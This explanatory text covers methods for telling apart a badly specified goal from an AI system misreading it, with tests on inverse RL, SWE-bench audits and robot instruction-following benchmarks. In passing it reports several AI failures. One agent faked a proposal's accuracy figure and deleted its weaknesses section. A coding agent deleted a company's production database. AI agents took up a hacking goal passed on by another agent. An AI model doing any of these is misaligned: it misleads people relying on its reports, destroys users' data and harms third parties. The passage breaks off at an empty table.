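Here A(s, a) compares action a with the best action available in situation s. It is zero for the best action and more negative for worse ones. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. An observer who knows the whole policy can then recover the reward up to two kinds of change. One adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Neither changes how policies rank in that environment, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless there. An observer who instead assumes perfect rationality learns which actions are best, but usually not how the other policies compare.

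The same approach works for the blocks. If the manufacturer's tests show that the reader swaps blocks 2% of the time, a failure rate of 11.6% gives m = (0.116 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.04) = 0.10.

The assumption could be wrong. If the reader actually errs 10% of the time in this user's kitchen and the human errs 2% of the time, the calculation still puts the human's error rate at 10%. The investigator would then blame the human for most of the failures, even though the reader caused most of them.

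Inferred rewards are similarly fragile. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an observer who assumes the formula above is guaranteed to rank policies correctly if the only error is in β, but has no such guarantee for any other error in the assumption. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no such guarantee for any error at all. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that a very mild mistake in the assumed model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

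Even if the assumption is right, a reward inferred from behavior in one environment can be unreliable in another. Skalse and Abate show that if actions have different effects in even one situation in the new environment, rewards that fit the old behavior equally well can disagree as much as their measure allows.

Combining different kinds of data is safer than relying on one assumption. Skalse and colleagues proved that two data sources together leave less uncertainty than either does alone, provided each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. For example, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing two experts in sufficiently different environments can identify a reward up to an added constant, provided both are maximizing the same reward. The comparison of two users similarly relied on both dealing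 with the same reader.

### Acts that narrow it down

The block example is especially hard for the observer because the robot has only two options. Real actions contain more detail, and some are much more likely under one explanation than the other.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) groups the mistakes of AI models that plan actions for robots. In 964 cases the model picked one plausible target without asking, such as the block on the right when the instruction didn't specify which block. An observer who saw only the robot's choice would learn little, since the robot might have done the same after misreading a precise instruction. In another 430 cases the model invented a target. In one, it described picking up and handing over a red card when there was none in the scene.

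No reading of any instruction supports picking up a card that isn't there. Even if the human had asked for a red card by mistake, a competent reader would have said there wasn't one. The invented card therefore shows that the system went wrong, but not that the human's request was right, because both sides can fail in the same run. It also doesn't show that the system misread the request, since the system may have misperceived the scene instead.

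Other acts are informative only under some standards. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that had to ensure a proposal's acceptance. The agent deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. The instruction's words arguably allow this under the literal standard. Under the reasonable-reader standard they clearly don't, so an observer who saw only the altered proposal would have good reason to suspect the agent, because an honest user is unlikely to have asked for made-up results.

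Differences between runs are a weaker clue. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that an underspecified instruction can lead an agent to follow different reasonable strategies in different runs, while the evaluator accepts only some of them. The agent can then seem to misread the instruction in some runs even if it never did. But an agent that interprets a clear instruction inconsistently could produce the same mix of passes and failures.

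The direction of the errors can also help. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid to a goal square. They placed a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. Since nobody had asked for the key, this suggests that the fault lay in the system rather than in the goal it was given. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The path alone doesn't show whether the model took the key to be part of its goal or knew the goal and went toward the key anyway.

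### What a record of the request adds

The simplest way to separate the human's errors from the reader's is to look at what the human supplied. Here are the expected results of 10,000 runs for the two cases that had the same failure rate:

| Block the human named | Block the robot took | Outcome | m = 10%, r = 2% | m = 2%, r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right one | The one named | Success | 8,820 | 8,820 |
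| Right one | The other one | Failure | 180 | 980 |
| Wrong one | The one named | Failure | 980 | 180 |
| Wrong one | The other one | Apparent success | 20 | 20 |

An observer who sees only outcomes counts 8,840 successes and 1,160 failures in both cases. With a record of the requests, the investigator can estimate m from the share of runs in which the human named the wrong block, and r from the share in which the robot took a block other than the one named. In the first case, m is 10% (980 + 20 of 10,000 runs) and r is 2% (180 + 20). In the second case, m is 2% and r is 10%. The investigator can also use the record to tell which error caused each failure and to find the 20 runs in which two errors canceled.

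All this depends on agreement about the correct reading of each request. "Pick up the block" has no agreed reading, so it doesn't fit any row of the table, and investigators have to count such requests separately. Mistakes about the correct reading also distort the estimates. If investigators got it wrong at random in 5% of runs, in the first case they would estimate m at 14% and r at 6.8%. That estimate of r is more than three times the true value, and most of the apparent misreadings would be the investigators' mistakes.

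The record also has to cover every person or AI that can give the system a goal. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and *Math for AI safety* notes that this goal came from another AI agent. An investigator who checked only the human instructions might conclude that the agents had badly misread them.

Inspecting the system can add information missing from both the request and the action. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal activity the model's map of its own position, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the probe's map. From outside, such a move looks like a failure to pursue the goal, but the probe's map suggests that the model was pursuing it using an incorrect map. Some of these matches are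 probably luck, since two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, and the probe identified only about 70% of squares correctly.

Inspecting the procedure in Alice's head might also show what she wants in the poker hand. If it estimates her chances from the cards, she wants the money, and if it estimates them from Bob's manner, she wants him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the parts of the procedure represent what they seem to represent.

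Even a complete record of requests and actions may not show what the system would have done with a different request. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two models of cause and effect fit everything an observer could see, but they make different predictions for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Under one model, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's choice would depend on which model it had learned, and its past behavior doesn't reveal that.

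Past behavior can still narrow the possibilities, and Bellot and colleagues calculate by how much. But their calculation assumes the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximize. If the AI's real objective might differ from the one the observer measures, and nothing is known about how the two are related, past behavior gives no information about its choices in the new situation.

Similarly, the traveler with the Thursday ticket might confirm from the log that they typed "Thursday", but they can't tell from it whether the agent would have booked the right flight if they had typed "Tuesday". They can test this directly by changing the request and running the agent again.

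## Testing the supplied goal by repairing it and running the same system again

If the traveler's typing error was the only problem, the agent should book the right flight once the request says "Tuesday". A repair-and-rerun test checks this by correcting the supplied goal and leaving everything else as it was:

1. Find out what the person wanted.
2. Write a reference goal, meaning a supplied goal that fully expresses that intention.
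3. Restore the environment, then run the same system several times with the original goal and several times with the reference goal.
4. Compare the failure rates.

The best evidence of what the person intended is something they wrote before the failure, such as a ticket or an earlier message. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 case in which a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. The user had wanted the agent to work only in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. A reference goal would add "change nothing outside staging".

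Ji and colleagues use a US access control standard to identify three things an agent has to know to act safely: what action the user wants, exactly which object it applies to, and whether it will affect a contained test system or a shared production one. A reference goal should specify all three. It should not explain how to do the job, for example by giving the exact command, because that could also help a system that had understood the request but couldn't carry it out.

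The "same system" includes the harness as well as the model. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the model Codex-5.1-mini did what the user wanted and nothing more in 25.3% of runs with one harness and 15.5% with another. The investigator also has to clear any memory of the failed attempt before the rerun.

One rerun is not enough, because the same system can succeed on a request in one run and fail on it in another. If the original request fails 30% of the time, a single rerun would succeed 70% of the time even if the repair changed nothing. Ten reruns in that case would all succeed only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The original goal also needs repeated runs. Investigators usually start from a case that went wrong, and if the system fails on that request only once in 50 runs, almost any rewording will seem to fix it.

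### Changing only the wording

UnderSpecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues (July 2026), makes this comparison on a large scale. It starts with clear instructions and makes them progressively vaguer, so each vague instruction already has a reference goal.

The benchmark has 69 tasks from software operations, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release, all based on documented incidents, security flaws or tool behavior. For each task, Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and produced 31 variants by swapping phrases. The instructions vary in how clear the intended action is (four levels), how certain the target is (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels), which gives 32 instructions per task and 2,208 in all. When the target is least certain, several objects fit its description.

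They ran five combinations of model and harness in sealed containers, with no human approving individual actions. A script rebuilt the starting state before every run, and a fixed set of rules compared the state before and after the run. A run counted as a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the right object and did nothing broader or more destructive than necessary. Only the wording varied within a task, so any difference in behavior between the variants came from the wording or from chance.

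| | Target uniquely named | Target least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Wrong-target actions, among those runs | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Safe successes, among those runs | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong-target actions, among all runs | about 7% | about 45% |
| Safe successes, among all runs | about 48% | about 5% |

The last two rows give rates among all runs, calculated by multiplying the rates among runs with an action by the share of runs in which the agent acted. They matter because agents act less often when the target is unclear, so the runs with an action are a different mixture of tasks and agents in each column. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 acted in 65.3% of runs when the target was clear and 36.4% when it was least certain. OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 hardly changed, going from 82.9% to 81.3%, so it has more weight in the second column. Among all runs,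 wrong-target actions still became more than six times as common.

Vagueness about the intended action did less harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share of wrong-target actions rose from 31.9% to 50.4% as the intention became less clear. Wording that signaled a greater risk of damage made almost no difference. An investigator can use the same design, repairing one part of a request at a time to see which part made the difference.

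The 9.6% figure comes from instructions that identified the target uniquely, so unclear wording about the target can't explain the cases where an agent acted on something else. This suggests that the agents sometimes misread even a clearly named target.

However, this figure isn't a clean measure of misreading. Six of the eight variants per task that name the target uniquely don't make the intended action fully clear, and an agent that is unsure what to do may change the wrong object. The figure also excludes runs in which the agent stopped, sometimes to ask a question. Some wrong-target actions may also come from an agent that read the target correctly but chose a clumsy command. Using only the fully explicit instructions would give a cleaner estimate, but it could still include errors caused by clumsy commands.

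In another 22.5% of the runs with a clear target and an action, the system went too far without touching a wrong object, for example by using a more destructive command than necessary. An investigator who counted only wrong targets would miss these failures.

Ji and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of models and harnesses that change quickly. They also warn against treating the rates as predictions for workplaces where people approve an agent's actions.

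### When a fuller goal rescues a weak reader

The main problem with this test is that a fuller instruction can also help a system that is bad at understanding clear ones. For example, replacing "azure" with "blue" fixes the failure of Röder and Eppe's robot, but only by avoiding a word the robot doesn't know.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they gave a robot policy text instructions with and without a goal image. Adding the image raised success from 59.0% to 73.1% on single-step tasks and from 0.2% to 30.9% on five-step chains. We can't tell from the gain alone whether the text instructions were unclear or the policy was poor at using text.

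The investigator can give the original goal to several competent people or AI models, working independently. They should have the same context as the system but not know what went wrong. Each writes down what they think the goal means, and the investigator compares their answers with each other and with the intended goal.

| Independent readers of the original goal | The reference goal cures the failure | The system still fails with the reference goal |
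|---|---|---|
| Agree on what the person wanted | Misinterpreted goal: the system needed more help than a competent reader | The fault is in the system, which may have misread the goal, not followed it or been unable to carry it out |
| Disagree with each other | Underspecified goal | Underspecified goal, plus a fault in the system |
| Agree on something else | Misspecified goal that points to the wrong target | Misspecified goal, plus a fault in the system |

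If there are only a few readers, they may agree by luck. When a goal has two equally natural readings, three readers will all pick the same one 25% of the time, and five readers about 6% of the time. The readers also have to be competent. The investigator can check this by giving them reference goals to interpret. A reader who gets those wrong can't show that the original goal was unclear.

### Audits of coding tasks

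OpenAI has commissioned several large reviews of this kind for SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an AI system a description of a real software problem and runs hidden tests on its solution. The description is the supplied goal, and the tests stand in for the intention.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three judging each task independently. They flagged 38.3% of the descriptions as underspecified. This is probably too high, because a serious objection from one developer was enough to flag a description. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of clear descriptions, independently of the others, the three would flag 27% of them (1 − 0.9³).

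After OpenAI removed tasks with unclear descriptions, unfair tests or other serious flaws, the best score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2%. OpenAI discarded the faulty tasks instead of fixing them, so this was not a repair test. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement didn't come only from keeping easier tasks.

The filtered set still had problems. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the original developers had fixed three problems with a mathematical function at once. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem but still failed the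 tests, so they had read the description correctly, but it was misspecified.

The same review shows that success doesn't prove a goal was adequate. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had information about this parameter from the software's release notes. An investigator who reruns a system on public material can miss a defect in the goal because the system already has the answer.

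OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after reviewing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the tasks were checked. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then searched the surrounding code for conventions that would resolve an apparent ambiguity, and a researcher made the final judgment. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The best models still pass 80.3% of the tasks. If the estimate is right, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones, some of which have tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

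Some broken tasks had descriptions that were clear but wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example where the description asked for one space but the hidden test required two. Independent readers would all agree on one space, so the investigator has to compare their answers with what was intended as well as with each other.

Unlike in the ideal check, the engineers in these reviews saw the hidden tests and the correct solution before judging the description. That helps them spot a mismatch, but someone who knows the answer may find it hard to judge what they would have understood without it. When investigating a single failure, it is better to have readers commit to an answer before seeing the tests or the solution.

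### AI models as readers

AI models make it easy to have many readers, but their agreement needs careful interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The judges flagged 40% of responses on average, so judges who flagged that share at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement among several judges, corrects for this:

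κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Average agreement was about 72%, compared with 52% expected by chance, which gives a chance-corrected score of (0.72 − 0.52) / 0.48 ≈ 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, not from oversights. For example, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another thought the omissions broke the rule about factual accuracy. The scenarios deliberately set values against each other, so agreement on everyday requests may well be higher.

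*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compared how five models read 56 rules adapted from a constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

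He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of readers who give answer y. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 if five readers all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. Entropy therefore distinguishes a single dissenter from a nearly even split, while a count of requests without full agreement treats them the same.

Some disagreement comes from how readers interpret the rules. He et al. told the five models how to interpret the most contested rules, for instance narrowly by their text or broadly by their purpose. This usually reduced disagreement without any change to the rules, but the most effective approach varied from rule to rule. An investigator should therefore tell readers whether to apply the literal, reasonable-reader or evidence standard. Otherwise, readers may disagree because they follow different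 standards, and the investigator may wrongly blame the wording.

Rewording can also produce agreement. He et al. used a language model to revise five rules, then tested the results on another model instructed to follow 12 different approaches to interpretation. The entropy of one rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when "must discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty became "must not promote or condone" it. But a response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new wording and arguably breaks the old one. They acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still expresses what its author intended. The same applies to a reference goal, so the person whose intention it is supposed to express should check it, even if every reader agrees on what it means.

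Audits now often combine AI models and people, but they use different cut-offs for when a goal counts as unclear. In its 2024 review, OpenAI rejected a task if one of three developers seriously objected, whereas in its review of SWE-Bench Pro it sent disagreements for further review. Models are useful for finding requests to check more closely, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a request is clear, because models with similar training may make the same mistake.

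### What goal images leave out and what they add

A goal image can be incomplete. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, point out that an image doesn't specify where an object outside the picture should go. It may also fail to show that one object belongs inside another, such as a spoon in a closed drawer. They suggest removing the ambiguity by using several images or choosing the camera position. A formal statement such as "the spoon is inside the drawer" can express containment directly.

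Pictures also contain many details unrelated to the goal, such as the lighting and the positions of other objects. Whether these details count depends on how the system is supposed to use the picture. In *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023), a goal image is an example of the finished task. If it shows an apple in a bowl, any arrangement with the apple in the bowl counts as success. Some of the training pictures came from a different successful attempt at the same task, so the robot had to learn to tolerate irrelevant differences. A system that tries to match the picture as closely as possible might move an unrelated object to where the picture shows it. An independent reader can't say whether that is a mistake without knowing which convention applies.

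In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), a policy that worked from goal images did worse in cluttered scenes than one that worked from simpler visual prompts. To make a goal image, a person first did the task by hand and could easily nudge neighboring objects. The paper suggests that these small shifts distracted the policy from the main task. To test this, researchers could return the neighboring objects to their original positions, take another picture and run the same policy with both images.

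In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a robot policy to work from hand-drawn sketches, so that the goal would leave out irrelevant detail. When the scene contained distracting objects, people rated this policy 1.5 times as high for doing the right task, and 1.63 times as high for precise placement, as a policy that worked from photographs. The two policies had different training, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the policy interpreting it. A fairer test would be to give the sketch policy both a sketch and a photograph of the same scene, since its training also included photographs as goals.

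Chatterjee and colleagues changed only the goal image, comparing pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a general-purpose image editor, with images of the true end state. One policy succeeded in 63.3% of single-step tasks with the editor's pictures and 73.6% with the true images. The better images prevented some failures, but the policy still failed in 26.4% of attempts with an image of the correct result.

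Small flaws can also build up when a task has several steps, because the editor uses each picture it generates as the starting point for the next. If the steps were independent, a success rate of 63.3% per step would let the robot complete all five about 10% of the time. With Gemini's pictures, it completed all five only 4.4% of the time. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute such losses to unwanted changes and a drifting background, which carry over from one picture to the next.

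### Checking a goal image

*Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives criteria for pictures that send a robot to a particular object in an unfamiliar home. A valid picture shows one object unambiguously, and if that object looks generic, as a toilet does, the picture includes enough of the surroundings to identify it. The picture doesn't have to be taken with the robot's camera or from its height, since a user would normally take it with a different device.

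They turned the first criterion into two numerical thresholds. More than 70% of the object's observable surface must be visible. The share of the picture that the object fills, c, must also exceed a minimum that grows with its observable surface area, A:

c > 0.0232 · A + 0.02

A potted plant can therefore take up less of the picture than a couch. The thresholds are strict, and only 17 of 178 candidate pictures of a typical chair qualified. Krantz and colleagues chose them partly to keep a natural mix of objects in their dataset, so other uses may need different thresholds.

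Their criteria are for finding an object, not for moving it. Together with the flaws that Batra, Chatterjee and their colleagues identified, they suggest this checklist for goal images in general:

- The right object is clearly visible, and nothing else in the scene fits the picture equally well.
- If the robot has to change something, the picture shows the right final state.
- Everything that matters is in view, including whether one object is inside another.
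- Nothing irrelevant has moved, appeared or disappeared compared with the current scene.
- The system can use a picture from this camera and viewpoint.
- The user and the system treat the picture the same way, either as an exact arrangement or as an example of the finished task.

The independent-reader check also works for pictures. The investigator shows people the current scene and the goal image and asks what the robot should change. If they mention an object unrelated to the task, the goal image probably needs repair. Software can do some of this checking. Chatterjee and colleagues' automated evaluator checks for faults such as moved, missing or invented objects, and its verdicts matched human judgments 91.7% of the time on 278 examples.

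A robot can still fail with a picture that meets the criteria. Krantz and colleagues trained a baseline agent on 3.5 billion steps of simulated experience and gave it only pictures that met their thresholds. In homes it hadn't seen during training, it reached the right object in 5.5% of trials.

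## Testing the reader by changing the goal in a fixed scene

A robot can do what someone asked without using the request. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on camera images alone and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also received instructions. The task could usually be inferred from the scene. If every training scene with a cabinet comes with an instruction to open it, a policy can learn to open cabinets without learning what the words mean.

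The experiment was repeated on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In three of its four parts, each scene has only one task, and the policy without instructions succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time. In the fourth part, ten tasks share one scene. The policy without instructions succeeded only 9.8% of the time there, about what it would get by doing the same task every time, while a policy with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time.

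Lian and colleagues express the problem as a limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the scene v. I(ℓ; a | v) is how much the action a then reveals about the instruction. If the scene determines the instruction, both are zero, and even consistent success in such scenes doesn't show that the policy used its instructions. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculated that H(ℓ | v) is 0.88 bits for LIBERO's training tasks, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks per scene. Their own benchmark has 3.78 bits, equivalent to about 14 tasks.

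An investigator can find out whether a system uses its goal by asking for something else in the same scene:

1. Restore the scene in which the system failed.
2. Write a counterfactual instruction, meaning a different, valid instruction for that scene. The system must be able to reach the new target, and its usual behavior must not satisfy the new instruction.
3. Run the system several times with each instruction.
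4. Count how often it goes for the new target, the old target and anything else.

The new instruction has to differ in meaning. "Grab the blue block" means the same as "pick up the blue block", so a robot that always takes the blue block would pass the test. This differs from UnderSpecBench, which varied the wording around a fixed intention.

### New requests in familiar scenes

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark for this test. It adds 50 new tasks to LIBERO's familiar scenes. Some involve objects that were only background during training, some take several steps, and some involve objects that the policies had not seen in fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the new task, and whether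 it completed the old training task instead.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The first three policies succeed on 94% to 97% of LIBERO's original tasks. The last column is the most informative because a robot that understood the new request but lacked the skill would more likely fumble with the new object than smoothly complete the old task.

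Still, a policy might fall back on the old task because it can't do the new one. To check this, Fang and colleagues took the old target out of the scene in one group of tasks and gave three of the policies the same new instructions. Average success doubled from 20% to 40%, so in many of the earlier failures the robot had the necessary skill. (Taking an object away also leaves less clutter, which may account for some of the gain.)

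Their remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, exaggerates whatever effect the instruction has on the robot's movement:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the movement the policy computes from the images alone, and a₁ is the movement it computes when it also gets the instruction. With ω = 1, the robot makes the movement a₁. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0.5, which pushes the movement further in the direction the instruction shifted it, but larger values make the robot clumsy.

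The simplest version gets a₀ by running the same policy with the instruction blanked out. This raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5% of runs, and the rate at which it completed the new task from 13.2% to 16.8%. This version can only amplify an existing effect, so the gain suggests that the instruction was already influencing π0.5 in the right direction, but too weakly. Getting a₀ from a separately trained image-only policy worked better. π0.5 then touched the requested object in 46.3% of runs and completed the new task in 21.7%, but it still completed the old task in 36.2%.

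The results on a real robot were similar. Fang and colleagues put three identical cups in a row and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one with each of the others. When they asked for the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials without guidance and 7 of 10 with it. Across all the real-robot scenes in their main comparison, guidance raised success by 17.2 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the policy doesn't have.

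Training on scenes that each serve many tasks did not solve the problem in RoboFollow, which has up to 16 tasks per scene and scores the choice of target separately from physical execution. On tasks involving color, size and shape, π0.5 got 100% on both scores with familiar instructions. When Guo and colleagues kept the layout but recombined words the policy already knew into new instructions, the target score fell to 32.4% and the execution score to 24.6%. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong target. Neither guidance of this kind nor the training method that Lian and colleagues propose closed the gap.

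### Using the words and still choosing wrongly

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmless changes, which leave the right action as it was, from changes that require a different action. Averaged over the four parts of LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded 96% of the time on the original tasks, 96% with reworded instructions and 87% when objects looked different. It succeeded only 27% of the time when objects swapped places and 26% when the instruction asked for something new. An average over all four kinds of change would have hidden this difference. The low score after object swaps also suggests that ignoring language is not the policy's only problem.

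Chen and colleagues then examined 381 runs with specially designed changes. The robot followed a movement it had learned in training, or a mixture of several, in 69% of them. It did what the change required, or came close, in 27%, and its behavior broke down in only 4%. Human annotators assigned these labels, and two of them agreed on the main distinction in 91% of the 117 runs that both judged.

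When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, the robot carried out another task it had been trained on, instead of the original one, in 21 of 30 runs. A policy that ignored language would not be expected to switch tasks when only the instruction changed.

The robot did respond to what it saw. In nine runs, Chen and colleagues replaced the object named in the instruction with a different one, placed 10 centimeters from the usual position. The robot reached for the wrong object every time, but it tracked the object to its new position.

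Chen and colleagues call this failure "instruction-action binding". The instruction selects a familiar movement and the camera images adjust it, but the policy doesn't combine the two to determine what the current scene requires. They attribute the failure to the training data. If all the demonstrations of an instruction show nearly the same movement, a policy that looks up a movement for each instruction fits the data as well as one that interprets the instruction, so more demonstrations of the same kind don't help.

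Their remedy is Equivariant Counterfactual Training, which pairs demonstrations that have the same instruction but need different movements because the scenes differ. The policy trains on both halves of a pair in the same update, using the sum of the two ordinary losses:

L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

Here s and s′ are the two scenes, ℓ is the shared instruction, and a and a′ are the correct movements. In a matched comparison, this raised average success from 36% to 59% with swapped objects, but only from 21% to 28% with new requests. On a real robot arm, with both policies trained on 400 demonstrations, success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

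The two scenes in a pair must look clearly different. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks in that part of LIBERO fell from 94% to 24%.

The training also helped only with the distinctions it covered. In one group of tasks, the robot always had to put a bowl somewhere. When the instruction named a new destination, the robot still used the old one in 29 of 30 runs before the training, and in only 3 afterwards. But when the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the bowl, because every training instruction in that group had mentioned the bowl. A policy can therefore pass the test for destinations and fail it for objects, so an investigator should change the part of the goal they suspect the system of misreading.

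### Opposite instructions and mismatched images

Another way to measure the instruction's influence is to keep it and change the picture. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, trained a policy on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target" and its opposite. The words alone settle the direction, so the picture shouldn't affect it. They tested 100 cases under each of four conditions:

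| Picture the policy received | Movements in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The one that belonged to the instruction | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Another picture of the same scene | 66% |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. The fall to 63% is hard to interpret because the policy had never worked without a picture, and the unfamiliar input alone may have made its choices more random. That doesn't explain the 35%, which is about three standard errors below chance. The opposing picture was therefore influencing the policy's choices more than the words were.

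This version of the test suits instructions such as "up" or "left". It doesn't work for "pick up the blue block", because even a perfect reader needs an accurate picture to find the block.

### Before a failure counts against the reader

The investigator should first make sure that the system received the new instruction. LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, stores each changed instruction inside a task file, but its released code took the instruction from the file's name. The policy therefore got the old instruction but was scored on the new task, so it would have failed even if it had followed its instructions perfectly. Chen and colleagues corrected this before running their own tests.

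The new instruction must also be clear, which independent readers can check in the same way as for a reference goal.

A system may also fail at the new goal because it lacks the ability to carry it out. In one part of LIBERO-PRO, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that took the target from the new instruction and picked it up using the exact positions of the objects. It succeeded in 90 of 100 runs, whereas π0.5 succeeded in 11%. This shows that the tasks were possible and the instructions usable, but not that π0.5 was able to do the tasks, because it had no list of exact positions. Better evidence of ability would be the same system handling the new target when the old one is absent, or in a different scene.

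*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a driving benchmark, tested systems on pairs of incompatible requests at the same spot, such as turning left or going straight at a junction. A driver with access to the hidden route completed each request, which confirmed that both were possible. Across six systems in simulation, 93.2% of successful runs came from pairs in which the system did not also complete the other request.

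That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the systems completed only about 5% of requests. A car that succeeded at random 8% of the time would lack a matching success 92% of the time. The results for one system, LMDrive, are stronger evidence. It completed 14 requests in all three wordings that You and colleagues tried, and never completed the opposite of any of them. So its successes weren't random, but it may have lacked the skill for the opposite maneuvers.

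If a failure persists through all these checks, the fault is in the system, but the system didn't necessarily misread the goal. Jiang and colleagues found that a policy can also register the right target without acting on it.

### What a pass shows

A system passes when its behavior matches each instruction. A change in behavior alone isn't enough, as shown by the robot that switched to some other learned task.

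A system can pass once by luck. You et al. point out that a system that ignores the instruction and chooses the first of two behaviors with probability p will pass a pair of instructions with probability p(1 − p), which can be as high as 25%. Repeating the test makes a lucky pass much less likely. With five runs per instruction, a system that chose by coin flip would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰).

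A reliable pass shows that the instruction influences what the system does in that scene, but not that the system interpreted the original instruction correctly. The word "azure" was not in the vocabulary of Röder and Eppe's robot. If they had asked it for the red cuboid and then the blue one, it could have passed every time and still have misinterpreted "azure". Wording can affect the result even when every word is common. None of the driving systems completed both requests of a pair in all three wordings.

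The test is therefore most useful together with the repair-and-rerun test. The table assumes that the counterfactual instruction was clear and within the system's ability:

| | The system follows the counterfactual instruction | It does not |
|---|---|---|
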